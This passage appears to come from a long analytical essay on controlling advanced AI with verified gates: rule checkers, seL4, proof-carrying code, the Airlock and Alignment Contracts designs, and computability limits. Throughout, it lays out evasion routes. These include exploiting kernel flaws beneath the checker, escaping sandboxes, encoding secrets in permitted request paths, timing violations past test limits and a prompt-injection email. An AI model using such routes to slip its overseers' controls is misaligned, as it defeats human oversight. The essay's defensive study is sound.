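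The grid AI is well placed for such an attack because its job is to send messages to the controller. A network driver, the operating system's network code and a program that interprets the message format all process data the AI chose before the rule engine compares a command with the 50,000-household limit. A flaw in any of them might let the AI take control of the operating system and operate the breakers directly, without changing the rules.

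Wang and colleagues want engineers to verify the module itself completely. They rely on the trusted computing platform to check the operating system at startup. This check stops an AI from replacing the operating system with a doctored copy, but it doesn't protect against bugs in the genuine one.

### What the experiments tested

In the main experiment, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, had to find a route across a grid of passable and impassable squares. Wang and colleagues generated ten random maps of each size and ran ten trials on each map.

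| Map size | Success, AI alone | Success, AI with the module |
|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | 90% | 100% |
| 5×5 | 70% | 100% |
| 7×7 | 10% | 100% |

Whenever the model tried to enter an impassable square, the module rejected the move, explained the violation and let it try again until it chose a legal step. This shows that a simple checker can reliably stop a clumsy AI from breaking a simple rule, though the feedback and extra attempts also contributed to the success rate. The module guarantees only that the model never leaves the road. A model could still deliberately avoid reaching the destination by stepping back and forth between two legal squares forever.

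In the other tests, the researchers attacked the controller. After they altered the module's program file, Linux refused to run it. After they altered the rule file, Linux refused to open it. They also ran a process named "malicious_ai" on the controller. The process tried to open the actuator port and received the error "Operation not permitted".

These results confirm that the researchers had configured standard Linux features correctly. GPT-4o-mini made mistakes but didn't attack anything, and nobody tried to forge a signature for the altered files. The malicious process was already running on the controller, which is a better starting position than H1 allows, but it only made ordinary access requests and stopped when Linux denied them. It didn't try to exploit a flaw in the kernel, which is where a capable attacker would start.

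### The record of verified software

Wang and colleagues argue that the module is simple enough for engineers to verify as "bug-free", and they suggest building it on an established rule engine such as Drools or CLIPS, which NASA developed. An engine's long use is weak evidence that it would withstand an attacker who looks for bugs nobody has triggered yet. Drools also runs on a Java virtual machine, a large program that would also have to be trusted.

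Formal verification is much better evidence. The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel, which is an operating system core that does as little as possible and leaves drivers and file systems to ordinary programs outside it. *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026) reports that seL4 has about 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly, and that verifying it took about 22 person-years. By comparison, Linux has more than 40 million lines.

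In July 2009 the seL4 team completed a machine-checked proof that the kernel's C code does what a formal specification describes. The proof rules out whole classes of bugs, including the overflow described above. The team and its successors later extended it to the compiled program on some types of processor, so users of those processors no longer have to trust the compiler. They also proved that the kernel keeps programs from altering or reading each other's data without permission. Proofcraft (2026), a company founded by leaders of the verification effort, finished the last of these proofs for 64-bit Arm processors in August 2026. A gate could use this isolation to give the module the only permission to use the actuator port.

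Verification finds many bugs that testing misses. *A survey on formal specification and verification of separation kernels* (2015) describes a project that found 160 bugs in the C code of a small kernel, 16 by testing and 144 during verification. Small size alone does not make a kernel secure. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, points to critical vulnerabilities in three commercial systems built on microkernels, QNX, INTEGRITY and Lynx.

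The proofs also depend on assumptions listed in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*. The hardware must work as the formal model predicts. About 340 lines of hand-written assembly code (on Arm) must be correct, and so must the management of the processor's caches. No device may overwrite the kernel's memory directly. The proof that secrets don't leak doesn't cover timing, so it wouldn't rule out Lampson's covert channels. The proofs also assume that the kernel has loaded correctly, and they leave out about 1,200 lines of startup code.

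The proof by Wang and colleagues covers loading the right program, and the seL4 proof starts roughly there, covering what a program does once it is running. A gate needs both, but even together they leave a gap, because a signature doesn't show that the developers wrote the startup code correctly.

Most of seL4's published security flaws lie outside the proofs. The security fixes in the July 2024 release all concerned unverified parts or configurations. But in July 2026, seL4 (2026) announced two flaws that also affected verified configurations. One, present in every earlier version, let a program with certain permissions crash the kernel on 32-bit Arm processors. The other let some programs interfere with a processor register belonging to another program. Neither contradicted a proof, because the proofs assume that cache maintenance and the code that switches between programs work correctly.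 A third flaw let an attacker run code inside the kernel, but only in an unverified configuration.

Other verified programs show much the same pattern. CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that its output behaves like its input. According to *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022), it has had far fewer bugs than ordinary compilers, and those found were in the specification or in parts that the proof assumes are correct. Most were in the last stage, which prints the assembly instructions. In April 2026 a researcher used Claude to test lean-zip, a data-compression program that AI agents had written and verified. sambowne and Spindler (2026) report in *Infosec Decoded Season 6 #27* that 105 million test runs turned up two bugs, both outside the verified code. One was a buffer overflow in the runtime of Lean, the language used for both the program and its proof.

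This is a good record for the proofs. It also tells a superintelligent attacker where to look.

### AI models as bug hunters

The prototype runs on Linux and signs its files with OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library. In 2026, AI models found serious flaws in both.

In October OpenAI ran an automated search of the Linux kernel with an unreleased cybersecurity model. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026), AI agents first selected the 7% of the code that matters for security and that low-privileged users can reach. Within 12 hours other agents reported 2,308 possible bugs there, and further agents reproduced 1,724 of them. The run produced working exploits for 948 distinct flaws, each giving an ordinary user full control of the machine despite standard desktop protections. It cost $1.2 million, or $1,279 per flaw. ENTER.CO's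 *OpenAI* reports that an earlier model found 166 such flaws in July for $513,690, about $3,100 each.

These are OpenAI's own figures, and the agents' reports were not always accurate. In an early run they claimed 200 successes, but human reviewers found that 20 of these had exploited a different flaw from the one assigned. The flaws they exploited instead were real and previously unknown, so these errors should not reassure defenders much. By the end of the ten-day project, kernel developers had fixed 61 of the flaws in the main version of Linux.

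An attacker can use these flaws only if it can already run programs on the machine. The "malicious_ai" process in the bypass test could do so, and an attacker in its position could have tried flaws of this kind. Under H1 the AI cannot run programs there, so it would first need a way in from outside, and such ways exist. In the same month, Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) described five attacks that an unreleased model had put together, including one that runs code on a Linux machine over a network without any action by the machine's user.

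A controller doesn't need most of what a desktop system contains, and a stripped-down Linux would expose much less, but the density of flaws is still worrying. The audited 7% came to about 2.8 million lines, so OpenAI found one exploitable flaw per 3,000 lines. At that rate, an unverified kernel the size of seL4 would contain about three. Although this estimate is crude, because flaws aren't spread evenly and Linux is unusually complicated, a single exploitable flaw is enough for an attacker.

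Much of the internet depends on OpenSSL, so it had received decades of scrutiny. *AI found 12 of 12 OpenSSL zero-days* reports that AI found all twelve vulnerabilities behind one set of security fixes. Three of them dated from 1998 to 2000, and one was older than OpenSSL, which had inherited it from a predecessor. The vulnerabilities varied in severity, and they don't show that an attacker could have forged a signature in the prototype. But Wang and colleagues argue that years of public use make rule engines and signing tools trustworthy, and that argument looks weak given that bugs survived for a quarter of a century in such an important library.

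However, some evidence suggests that a program can run low on bugs that current AI models are able to find. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), the lead developer of curl, a common tool for transferring data, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found a single vulnerability in curl. He considers the excitement about the model mostly marketing. Earlier AI tools had already found many of curl's easier bugs. Linux may be moving in the same direction. Its creator, Linus Torvalds, wrote in November that fixes were arriving faster than new reports, "and that sounds lovely if true", according to ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel*.

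A superintelligent system would presumably find bugs that today's models miss. A proof is better protection because it covers every input, including those nobody has thought of. AI is also making proofs easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that people had missed for years. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (2026) reports that the proofs run to 180 million lines. Nobody will read them, but a small program can check them. People can then concentrate on whether Claude proved the statements they care about, since formal proofs establish "exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean" (Trustworthy Systems, *The Proof*).

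The claim that engineers can build a small checker without bugs is plausible if "without bugs" means that the checker matches its specification. After 17 years of seL4 and a year of very capable bug-hunting models, this is probably the strongest part of Wang and colleagues' argument. But the claim covers only the module, not the Linux system beneath it, which has thousands of times as much code as seL4 and no comparable proof. A more convincing controller would run a verified module on a verified kernel, with verified code to read the AI's messages and as few other components as possible.

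Such a controller would still need maintenance. The seL4 developers have since audited code that their proofs don't cover, and they thanked Anthropic in the announcement of the release that followed for reporting a number of the problems. An operator who installed a verified version for 32-bit Arm in 2014, when seL4 became open source, could have run it for twelve years with the cache flaw in it. Fixing it required someone to discover the flaw, the operator to hear about it, and an authorised person to sign and install a new kernel.

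## Requiring a machine-checked proof before each action

The seL4 and CompCert proofs concern programs that change slowly. An AI agent keeps choosing new actions, and no human team could prove each one safe in time. Several designs therefore require the AI to write the proofs. It may take an action only after a small trusted program has checked its proof that the action breaks no rule.

### Proof-carrying code

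The method comes from operating systems. Some programs run faster inside the kernel, but loading untrusted code there puts the whole machine at risk. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, proposed that the kernel publish a safety policy and accept code that comes with a formal proof of compliance. Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) gives the technical details.

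Suppose a stranger offers a machine-code routine that adds up a list of numbers. The policy lets the routine read only certain memory addresses. The receiving computer works through the instructions and builds one long logical statement. Each instruction that reads memory adds the condition that the address it reads is readable under the policy. For each loop, the stranger has to supply an invariant, a claim that is true at the start of every pass, such as "this register holds a list and that one holds a whole number". The statement also includes the conditions that the invariant is true when the loop begins, that each pass preserves it, and that the routine ends with a result of the right type.

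If the whole statement is true, the routine is safe. The stranger has to prove the statement, and the receiver only has to check the proof once before running the routine any number of times. The receiver must be the one to build the statement, because a stranger who chose it could supply a valid proof of something irrelevant.

A signature on the routine would show only who produced it. Necula considers this weak protection, since even trusted people make mistakes and sometimes act maliciously. With a proof, it doesn't matter who wrote the code. If someone tampers with the code or the proof in transit, the check usually fails, and if it still succeeds, the altered code is also safe.

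The trusted part can be very small. *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* (2002), a Princeton report, describes a system whose logic, safety rule and checker together take fewer than 2,700 lines of code, less than a third the size of seL4's C code.

This division of labour suits an AI that is more capable than its overseers. Finding a proof can take enormous ingenuity, but checking one is mechanical, because it only involves confirming that each step follows from earlier steps by a listed rule. Checking doesn't require understanding the AI's plan, and the AI cannot persuade the checker to accept an invalid proof. A more capable AI can justify more of the actions it wants to take, but the standard for accepting them stays the same.

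Proofs also have an advantage over signatures, which an attacker with unlimited computing power could forge. No amount of computing power can produce a proof of a false statement in a consistent logic, because no such proof exists. The attacker would have to find a bug in the checker instead. One bug could be enough if it let them prove a contradiction, because every other statement follows from a contradiction.

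### Hardware that runs only proved code

*Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) extends proof-carrying code to the control of artificial general intelligence, and argues that no other path guarantees control. A GPU, the kind of processor that runs most large AI models, would check each program and run it only if it carried a proof of compliance with the GPU's specification. Secure hardware would apply similar checks to the actions of robots, drones and factories. Further contracts would restrict how anyone may change these checks, for example by setting a voting procedure.

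Their example is a terrorist group that wants to use AI to design a virus, hire a laboratory to make it and release it with drones. The machines involved at each stage would require a proof of safety before acting, so the attack could be stopped without anyone discovering the plot. The design software would not produce the virus, the data centre would not run uncertified AI programs, the synthesis machine would not make the DNA, and the drones would not take off.

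Tegmark and Omohundro would apply the proof requirement first to nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories, then to GPUs, the factories that make them and their supply chains. Their concern about the weapons has some basis, since by their account the code meant to prevent an unauthorised launch of US nuclear missiles was 00000000 for 15 years.

The most radical part of the programme is to replace the AI's neural network with verified code. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that powerful systems will generally not be deployed as neural networks, because the insides of a network are too messy to verify. Networks would discover algorithms, and other tools would turn these into ordinary code with proofs. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes an automated method that studied a network trained to add numbers and wrote a Python program that does the same. His team then used the verification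 language Dafny to prove that the program adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training data. This is a toy example, as he says, because algorithms for addition were already known. It is not known whether the abilities of a large language model can be described briefly enough to verify. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, doubts in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that explicit software will match machine learning on the tasks machine learning does best.

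Tegmark and Omohundro also mention the more modest option of leaving the network as it is and requiring proofs for the actions it recommends. Most recent progress in this area has been of this kind.

### What a proof costs

The main obstacle used to be the time and effort needed to write proofs. A proof effort like the one behind seL4 is far too slow for an agent that acts every few seconds. Tegmark and Omohundro were counting on AI to speed up the work. They pointed out that an OpenAI model had proved 56.5% of the theorems in the MetaMath library in 2020, and a group at Meta had reached 82.6% in 2022.

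By 2026, Claude was proving properties of whole software libraries, which suggested that AI could make formal proof practical. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) cite a substantial proof of compiler correctness that a researcher developed with a language model, and they argue that AI is removing the historic cost of formal methods. However, none of these results shows how much it would cost to produce a proof for each action. Ciliberto and colleagues leave measuring the cost of the whole process, and how often an agent finds the proofs it needs in time, to future work. They add that such a test must also count completed tasks, because a system that refuses every request commits no violations.

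### A travel agent that nobody has to trust

Ciliberto and colleagues illustrate their design with the example of a family that hires a travel agency to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The agency gives the work to an AI agent, which the family can't inspect and which may favour hotels that pay the agency a commission.

The two sides sign a contract in a formal language. Its clauses must hold at every instant:

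- The agent may commit at most €2,000, including fees.
- The passport may go only to the designated consulate.
- Every hotel it books must have a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.

An AI model called the "expert" supplies the ratings, which are treated as true. Both sides fix its prompt at signing. The family also deposits €300 in escrow. The agency gets the money if all three nights are booked and the visa is granted, and the family gets it back if the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass.

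The agent runs inside the Airlock, a sealed software environment that holds the passport and the escrow. Both sides use attestation, a statement signed by a chip, to verify which software the Airlock is running. The agent can affect the outside world only by sending the Airlock a request to use one of five tools, which rate a hotel, book a room, download mail, send the passport and collect the escrow. Each request must include a proof in Lean.

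The Airlock itself works out what the agent has to prove, which Ciliberto and colleagues call the obligation. Every tool has a model that lists the states a call might lead to, including those it passes through on the way. For a €900 booking, the total commitment may rise by up to €900 and the hotel may join the list of bookings. Let *v* be what the agent can see, *i* the details of its request, C the clauses and D the tool's model. The core of the obligation is:

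for every *s* with View(*s*) = *v* and C(*s*), and every *s′* with D(*i*, *s*, *s′*), C(*s′*) holds.

If the clauses hold now, they must hold in every state the call could lead to. The agent doesn't see everything (for example, the contract hides the passport's contents from it), so the proof must cover every present state compatible with what it does see. The model must also allow at least one outcome. Otherwise, a request outside the model would pass automatically, because there would be no outcomes to check.

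The example session runs roughly as follows.

| The agent's request | Result |
|---|---|
| Book the agency's partner, Hotel Belvedere, for €260 | Refused, because the hotel has no rating |
| Rate Hotel Belvedere | 5 |
| Rate it again | 5, because the first rating is on record |
| Rate Hotel Aurora | 8 |
| Book Hotel Aurora for one night at €900 | Booked |
| Send the passport to an address from an email | Refused, because the address is not approved |
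| Collect the escrow | Refused, because the visa is still pending |
| Collect the escrow after the consulate grants the visa | €300 paid to the agency |

The proof for Hotel Aurora is simple. Commitments start at zero and rise to at most €900, which is below the €2,000 limit, and the rating of 8 is above 7. The contract sets no nightly limit, so the agent can spend €900 on the first night as long as the other two cost no more than €1,100 in total.

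The passport request is an example of prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI reads. An email claims that the visa office wants the passport at a new address, and the agent believes it. A detection filter would have to recognise the email as an attack, and a clever enough email would get past it. The Airlock instead requires the agent to prove that the new address belongs to a list containing only the consulate, without examining the email's intent. The address isn't on the list, so no proof exists. The agent can't email the document itself either, because the Airlock never gives it the passport's contents. The Airlock blocks the request whether the agent is naive, hijacked or malicious, and nobody needs to know which. This is the clearest case of enforcement without detection among the designs so far.

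Prices and deadlines move while the agent looks for a proof, so the Airlock repeatedly runs a control step between the agent's requests. Each step checks the current situation and, if waiting any longer could break a clause, ends the contract and refunds the family. The agent states how many steps its proof allows for, and the proof must cover every change that could occur during them. The Airlock discards any request whose proof arrives too late.

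The main theorem follows by induction. The contract starts only in a state that satisfies the clauses. Every request with a valid proof preserves them. The control step also preserves them, and the contract's writers supply a proof of this at the start. The clauses therefore hold at every instant, whatever requests the agent makes.

Requiring a proof improves on the signed rule checker in two ways. First, Wang and colleagues need traffic specialists to write rules that allow only acceptable commands in every situation, so the specialists must work out in advance when braking or steering would cause a crash. With proofs, the people specifying the task state that the car must not crash and describe how it moves, and the AI must prove that its chosen manoeuvre is safe. Second, the design makes explicit that a safe fallback must exist. If no control step could keep a skidding car on the bridge,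 the proof about the control step fails and the contract never starts.

### What has to be true outside the proof

The main theorem is about the Airlock's records and the tools' models. Ciliberto and colleagues give further conditions under which the theorem also protects the family, and the €900 booking illustrates these conditions.

Coverage means that a tool's model includes everything that can happen during a call. If the hotel adds a €50 tax and the record rises to €950, the call has reached a state that the proof did not cover. Fidelity means that the records stay true. If the hotel charges €950 while the record still shows €900, the clauses hold for the recorded amount, but the family has paid €50 more. Fidelity also depends on what a record means. If the hotel cancels on Tuesday, a record that it confirmed the booking on Monday is still true, but a record that the family has a room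 becomes false.

Adequacy requires that C(*s*) imply Safe(*w*) whenever *s* correctly describes the real situation *w*. Sometimes arithmetic is enough to prove this. Suppose the family pays through two services, and neither charges more than the Airlock has recorded for it. If the recorded amounts total at most €2,000, the real charges do too. Adequacy does not guarantee that Safe expresses what the family cares about. For example, a contract that requires a flight and a hotel but not matching dates would permit a useless trip.

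The agent must also be isolated, so that it can affect things only through its requests. Ciliberto and colleagues stress that none of their assumptions concerns the agent, so the parties can justify them once and then admit any agent. This is true of the logic, but whether a particular sandbox isolates an agent depends a lot on how good the agent is at escaping. They suggest a container or a lightweight virtual machine. Containers share the host's operating system kernel, usually Linux, including the flaws that AI models have been finding in it. The Airlock's own software could be attacked too. Ciliberto and colleagues chose Lean for both the proofs and the Airlock program, and Lean's runtime was the source of one of the lean-zip bugs. A superintelligent agent that wanted to send the passport elsewhere would probably look for flaws like these rather than for a proof.

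Other risks remain even if the sandbox holds. The third clause guarantees a high rating from the expert but not a pleasant stay, because a hotel could write its description to win that rating. If the agent's model runs on an outside company's servers, that company receives everything the agent sees. The agent can also stall for 30 days and never finish the job without breaking a clause, although it then loses the €300. Finally, binding agreements can help people with bad aims by making threats more credible and harmful cooperation more stable.

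### Alignment Contracts

*Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, May 2026) describes a related design in which a monitor decides whether to allow each action without requiring a proof from the agent. In its example, a security firm hires out an AI agent to look for weaknesses in a client's websites. The agent may contact only the client's servers, use only two read-only types of web request, make at most 10,000 requests and report only to the operator. For each attempted action, the monitor checks the target, the type of action, the list of forbidden actions, the number of requests left and any declared disclosure. If a malicious web page contains an instruction to send the findings to an outside server, the monitor blocks the request because that server is out of scope.

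Their soundness theorem states that for every finite sequence of proposed actions, the sequence that the monitor allows satisfies the contract. This holds because an empty sequence satisfies the contract, a refused action changes nothing, and the monitor allows an action only after checking that the contract still holds. Lean has verified the proof.

Because the theorem is close to a definition, it depends heavily on its assumptions. The main one is that the monitor receives a correct description of every relevant action before it takes effect, and that no action goes ahead after a refusal. David and colleagues call this the Effect Observability Assumption. It is the same as Anderson's requirement that the reference monitor always be invoked, and Lean cannot verify it for a real installation. The assumption is also easy to violate by mistake. A monitor in the operating system kernel gets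 web traffic after encryption and can't distinguish a request that reads a page from one that submits data, so the monitor has to run at a higher layer, where requests are still readable. If the agent acquires a tool that accesses the hardware directly, the theorem no longer applies.

David and colleagues acknowledge that the monitor's description of a request includes the server, the method and the size, but not the path of the page requested. An agent could therefore encode a secret in the paths of permitted requests. The monitor would record these as ordinary page views, but an attacker who controlled the client's server could read the secret.

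The monitor of David and colleagues needs only simple tests that always give an answer, so honest agents never have to search for a proof. The Airlock, by contrast, accepts clauses that no program could decide in general, and its guarantee covers what happens while a call is still running. Both designs need complete control over the agent's access to the world, which neither provides.

### A proof about a model

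Critics of formal verification for AI safety mostly accept the logic but object that a proof concerns a model of the world, and the world may differ from the model. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), illustrates this with the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers formally verified that bugs in the lander's software would not cause it to fail. They did not prove that it would land, or even that a defective transistor wouldn't stop the software. About half of all Mars missions have failed. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes roughly 20% of the failure risk to software, so even perfect software verification would leave about 80% of the risk.

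Such proofs are much harder in biology. Dickson argues that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body over years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of its kind covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, deliberately minimal cell, while a human body has around 36 trillion cells. Hatfield-Dodds says that Tegmark and Omohundro are asking for something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He also objects to the general strategy of adding a world model so that there is something to prove theorems about. He says of the problem that this has "just moved it around a bit", since someone must now show that the model is accurate.

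Defenders reply that the useful proofs are narrower. A commenter on Dickson's post points out that proponents have also proposed machines that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, and DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Such proofs look feasible because checking a DNA sequence against a list only requires comparing symbols, not simulating a human. But the list contains only pathogens that somebody thought of, and the main worry about a superintelligent system is that it would design a new one.

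Another reply to *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, apparently by Omohundro, agrees with most of Dickson's specific points but not with his conclusions. It argues that the coming decade will bring much more powerful adversaries and AI systems that are much better at mathematics. More powerful adversaries would make guarantees valuable, but that doesn't show guarantees are possible. Events so far support the prediction about mathematical ability, which would make proofs easier to produce, but a better prover only proves more facts about the model, not that the model matches the world.

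Suppose an AI running a city's power grid must prove that a command will leave no more than 50,000 households without power. Opening one breaker pushes current onto other lines, and an overloaded line disconnects itself, which can start a chain of failures. A model that includes the capacity of every line would reveal that a command starts such a chain, but a table of households per breaker would not. Even with the better model, if a single protective relay trips at a lower current than the value in the model, the AI can supply a valid proof for a command that blacks out the city.

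Moving the problem can still be worthwhile, because a payment service or a relay is simpler than a superintelligent agent, changes little from day to day and doesn't try to deceive its inspectors. But the model has to be accurate even in rarely used details, because a hostile agent will look for the one relay with the wrong entry, an error that years of normal operation may never have revealed. The gap between model and reality is smallest when the thing to protect is itself a record, such as a bank balance or a list of who has received a file, and the gate controls every way of changing it. Hotel bookings come close to meeting these conditions, but epidemics and persuasion don't.

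Ciliberto and colleagues accept that a proof can't show that a model matches the world. They propose that the parties list every assumption and either prove it, make someone responsible for it, reduce the risk through measures such as testing and monitoring, or knowingly accept the risk. This is sensible, but the Airlock still can't detect when an assumption fails. If the payment service stops enforcing its limits on charges, the agent's proofs remain valid and the Airlock keeps accepting them. The family learns of an overcharge only when a person or program compares the service's statements with the Airlock's records.

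## What no checker can decide in advance

The Airlock refuses every request that arrives without a valid proof, including some harmless ones. Nobody can build a better checker that correctly determines, for any program an AI submits, whether the program would ever break a rule. This follows from a result that Alan Turing published in 1936, and it applies to superintelligent overseers as well as human ones.

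### A puzzle followed by a forbidden act

Suppose an AI submits a short program to run on a city's power grid. The program tests whether each even number, starting from 4, is the sum of two primes. If it finds one that isn't, it opens every breaker in the city. Goldbach's conjecture holds that no such number exists. Computers have found no exception below 4 × 10¹⁸, but nobody has proved the conjecture. The program is safe exactly when the conjecture is true, so certifying the program as safe would mean proving the conjecture. Pérez-Acle (2026) uses this example in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, with a safe in place of the breakers.

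Someone may prove Goldbach's conjecture one day, but Turing showed that no single method answers all questions of this kind. His halting problem asks whether a given program, run on a given input, will ever stop. Suppose a checker D always answers correctly. Then a programmer can write a program G that reads any program's code and uses D to check whether that program would stop when given its own code. If D answers "stops", G loops forever, and if D answers "loops", G stops. When G receives its own code, either answer from D is wrong, so D cannot exist.

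A perfect harm checker would solve the halting problem. To find out whether a program M stops, one could write a second program that simulates M and then opens every breaker. The second program does harm exactly when M stops, so checking it for harm would reveal whether M stops.

Rice's theorem of 1953 extends this to nearly everything people might want to know about a program. It covers any property, such as never contacting an outside server, that depends on what programs do rather than how their code looks, and that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it has such a property.

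### What the containment argument rules out

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) apply this reasoning to AI. They define a superintelligent machine as one that takes the state of the world as its input, acts on the world, and can simulate any other program. They call it containable if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. Such a strategy needs a harm checker, and the argument about M shows that no general harm checker exists, so they conclude that containment is incomputable.

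The theorem rules out a procedure that takes any program and any input, always finishes, and always gives the right answer about harm. This is much less than the paper's title suggests. A strategy that blocks every program prevents all harm, and fails the paper's definition only because it also blocks harmless programs. The proof itself relies on a form of containment, since it assumes that a simulated machine is isolated from the outside world and can't hurt anyone.

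The theorem also doesn't stop anyone from proving that a particular program is safe. Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with abstract machines that have only five states. When they wrote, about 40 of these machines seemed to run forever, but nobody had proved it. In 2024 an online collaboration settled all the remaining cases with a machine-checked proof. People can still solve hard cases one at a time, even though no general method exists.

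Alfonseca and colleagues reply that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs, whereas a superintelligence would use a general-purpose language and take in the whole state of the world, because people want its help with epidemics, poverty and climate change. The objection about language is weak, since seL4's developers wrote it in C and still proved it correct. The objection about scope is serious, but it concerns how much usefulness people would lose by accepting only verified programs, which computability theory doesn't measure.

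### What evidence can settle

Pérez-Acle considers a gatekeeper that reads the programs an AI assistant submits. It has two rulebooks, one for programs it may allow and one for programs it must refuse, and every entry needs a certificate, which is finite evidence that a machine can check. He asks whether each rulebook can cover everything it should. Most of the ideas he uses are decades old, as he acknowledges, but treating the two rulebooks separately reveals a difference between kinds of rule.

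| Rule | Can evidence confirm every violation? | Can evidence confirm every compliant program? |
|---|---|---|
| Never open the safe | Yes | No |
| Publish the same report whichever of two secret memos the program received | No | No |
| Eventually answer every customer | No | No |

For the safe, a certificate of violation is a number of steps. The gatekeeper checks it by running the program for that many steps and seeing the safe open. If the safe stays closed for a thousand steps, it could still open on the next one. No other kind of certificate can cover every program that never opens the safe, because the gatekeeper could then solve the halting problem.

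Confidentiality is worse because even a leak can be impossible to confirm. Suppose a program publishes a 0 immediately if it received memo A. If it received memo B, it works on a puzzle first and publishes the 0 only if it finds a solution. If the puzzle has no solution, the second report stays empty forever, so the reports differ and the program leaks which memo it had. But at any given moment, an observer can't distinguish a run that will stay silent from one that is merely slow. (Pérez-Acle's observer ignores timing. A real one might learn the secret from the delay, which is one of Lampson's covert channels.)

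Observing a program for a finite time also can't confirm or refute that it will eventually answer every customer. A program that has answered every customer so far may ignore the next one, and a customer who has waited a year may still get an answer tomorrow.

The reason is the same in all three cases. Evidence can confirm that a program belongs to a category of behaviour only if a finite record of visible events settles the matter, whatever the program does later. Pérez-Acle therefore advises rule writers to ask for something a program visibly does, such as publishing a signed attestation before it acts. This is good advice where it applies, but most of the rules people want for a dangerous system require that it never do something, and no finite record can confirm that. Violations of such rules can in principle be detected, but the evidence is conclusive only once the violation has happened,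 for example when a safe has already been opened.

### Longer rulebooks and shorter deadlines

Making a rulebook longer does not let it certify every safe program. Suppose a program searches for a certificate of its own safety and opens the safe if it finds one. If the rulebook certified this program, the program would open the safe, and the certificate would be false. A sound rulebook, meaning one that never certifies an unsafe program, therefore cannot certify this one. The search never succeeds, the safe stays shut, and the program is safe but uncertified. The program needs only the rulebook's checking code and a fixed amount of extra code, so every sound rulebook of *n* bits omits a safe program of roughly *n* bits. Pérez-Acle built such programs for four simple checkers, each with about 940 characters of extra code. Adding the omitted program to the rulebook creates a new rulebook, which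 omits another safe program.

Time limits help more, but checking a program may then take as long as running it. If every program must finish within an hour, the gatekeeper can run it in a sandbox for an hour and see what it does. No gatekeeper can always give the right answer faster than that, because a program could run the gatekeeper on its own code and do the opposite of what it predicts. Any verdict that leaves the program enough time to do this will be wrong. Pérez-Acle tested eight gatekeepers against programs written to defeat them this way. The one that simulated the program for the whole time limit was right at every limit he tried, and the seven faster ones were wrong at every limit.

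Real computers have finite memory, so in principle a checker could run a program until it repeats an earlier state. But even 256 bits (32 bytes) of memory allow 2²⁵⁶ states, too many to work through. Pérez-Acle also proves that a checker that is always right needs roughly as much memory as the programs it checks, or more. This conflicts with Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor be small enough to analyse completely. A small checker therefore can't always be right about the programs a very large AI might write.

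Ordinary programs rarely cause this trouble. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions, of which 1.6% were unsafe. Among the 24-instruction programs, running each one for 8 steps missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones, and running each for 32 steps missed 0.2%. Tests of 128 steps or more missed none at any program length. Confidentiality tests wrongly rejected up to 0.37% of the compliant programs no matter how long the tests ran, because the rejected programs published the same endless report at different speeds.

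A test that works this well on random programs may be good enough for software that people write in good faith, but it is poor evidence about a superintelligent system, which could read the test and delay its violation until step 129.

### Refusing whatever is unproved

A gate does not have to classify every program. Let *O* be the programs it is obliged to admit, *P* all the programs that comply with the rules, and *A* the programs it actually admits. It does its job if

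*O* ⊆ *A* ⊆ *P*.

By Pérez-Acle's admission theorem, a gate that always reaches a verdict can do this exactly when some set *A* between *O* and *P* has a membership test that always finishes. If *O* contains only two-line programs that load a number and return it, the test is trivial. If *O* contains every compliant program, the task is again impossible. Linux already has a gate of this kind for small programs that users load into the kernel. It admits only programs it can prove safe, so it rejects some safe ones. The Airlock applies the same principle to single actions.

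A policy that admits no unsafe machines can lose usefulness by rejecting safe ones too. To gauge this loss, Pérez-Acle examined every possible machine of three, four and five states in a simple model. The crudest safe policy admits a machine only if it contains no forbidden operation. It never admitted an unsafe machine, but the share of safe machines it admitted fell from 71.9% at three states to 47.3% at five. Under a similar policy for confidentiality, the share fell from 35.3% to 10.9%. Both policies are crude, and better tests would admit more safe machines.

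When a checker rejects a safe program because it can't certify it, an honest AI can often rewrite the program into one the checker can certify. For example, a program that searches for an exception to Goldbach's conjecture becomes easy to certify if it prints any exception it finds instead of opening circuit breakers. A more capable AI would also find more of the safety proofs that exist. Such rejections are hardest to avoid in an emergency, when the best action is unusual and nobody has time to look for a proof.

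Refusal is also safe only when a program can obey the rule by doing nothing. A duty to act, such as answering every customer, needs a proved fallback like the Airlock's control step.

### Judging one step at a time

A gate can also let the program run and check each action as the program attempts it. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider worked out which rules such a monitor can enforce. His monitor tracks the steps taken so far and stops the program if the next one would break the rule. It has no information about later steps or about what the program would have done in other circumstances.

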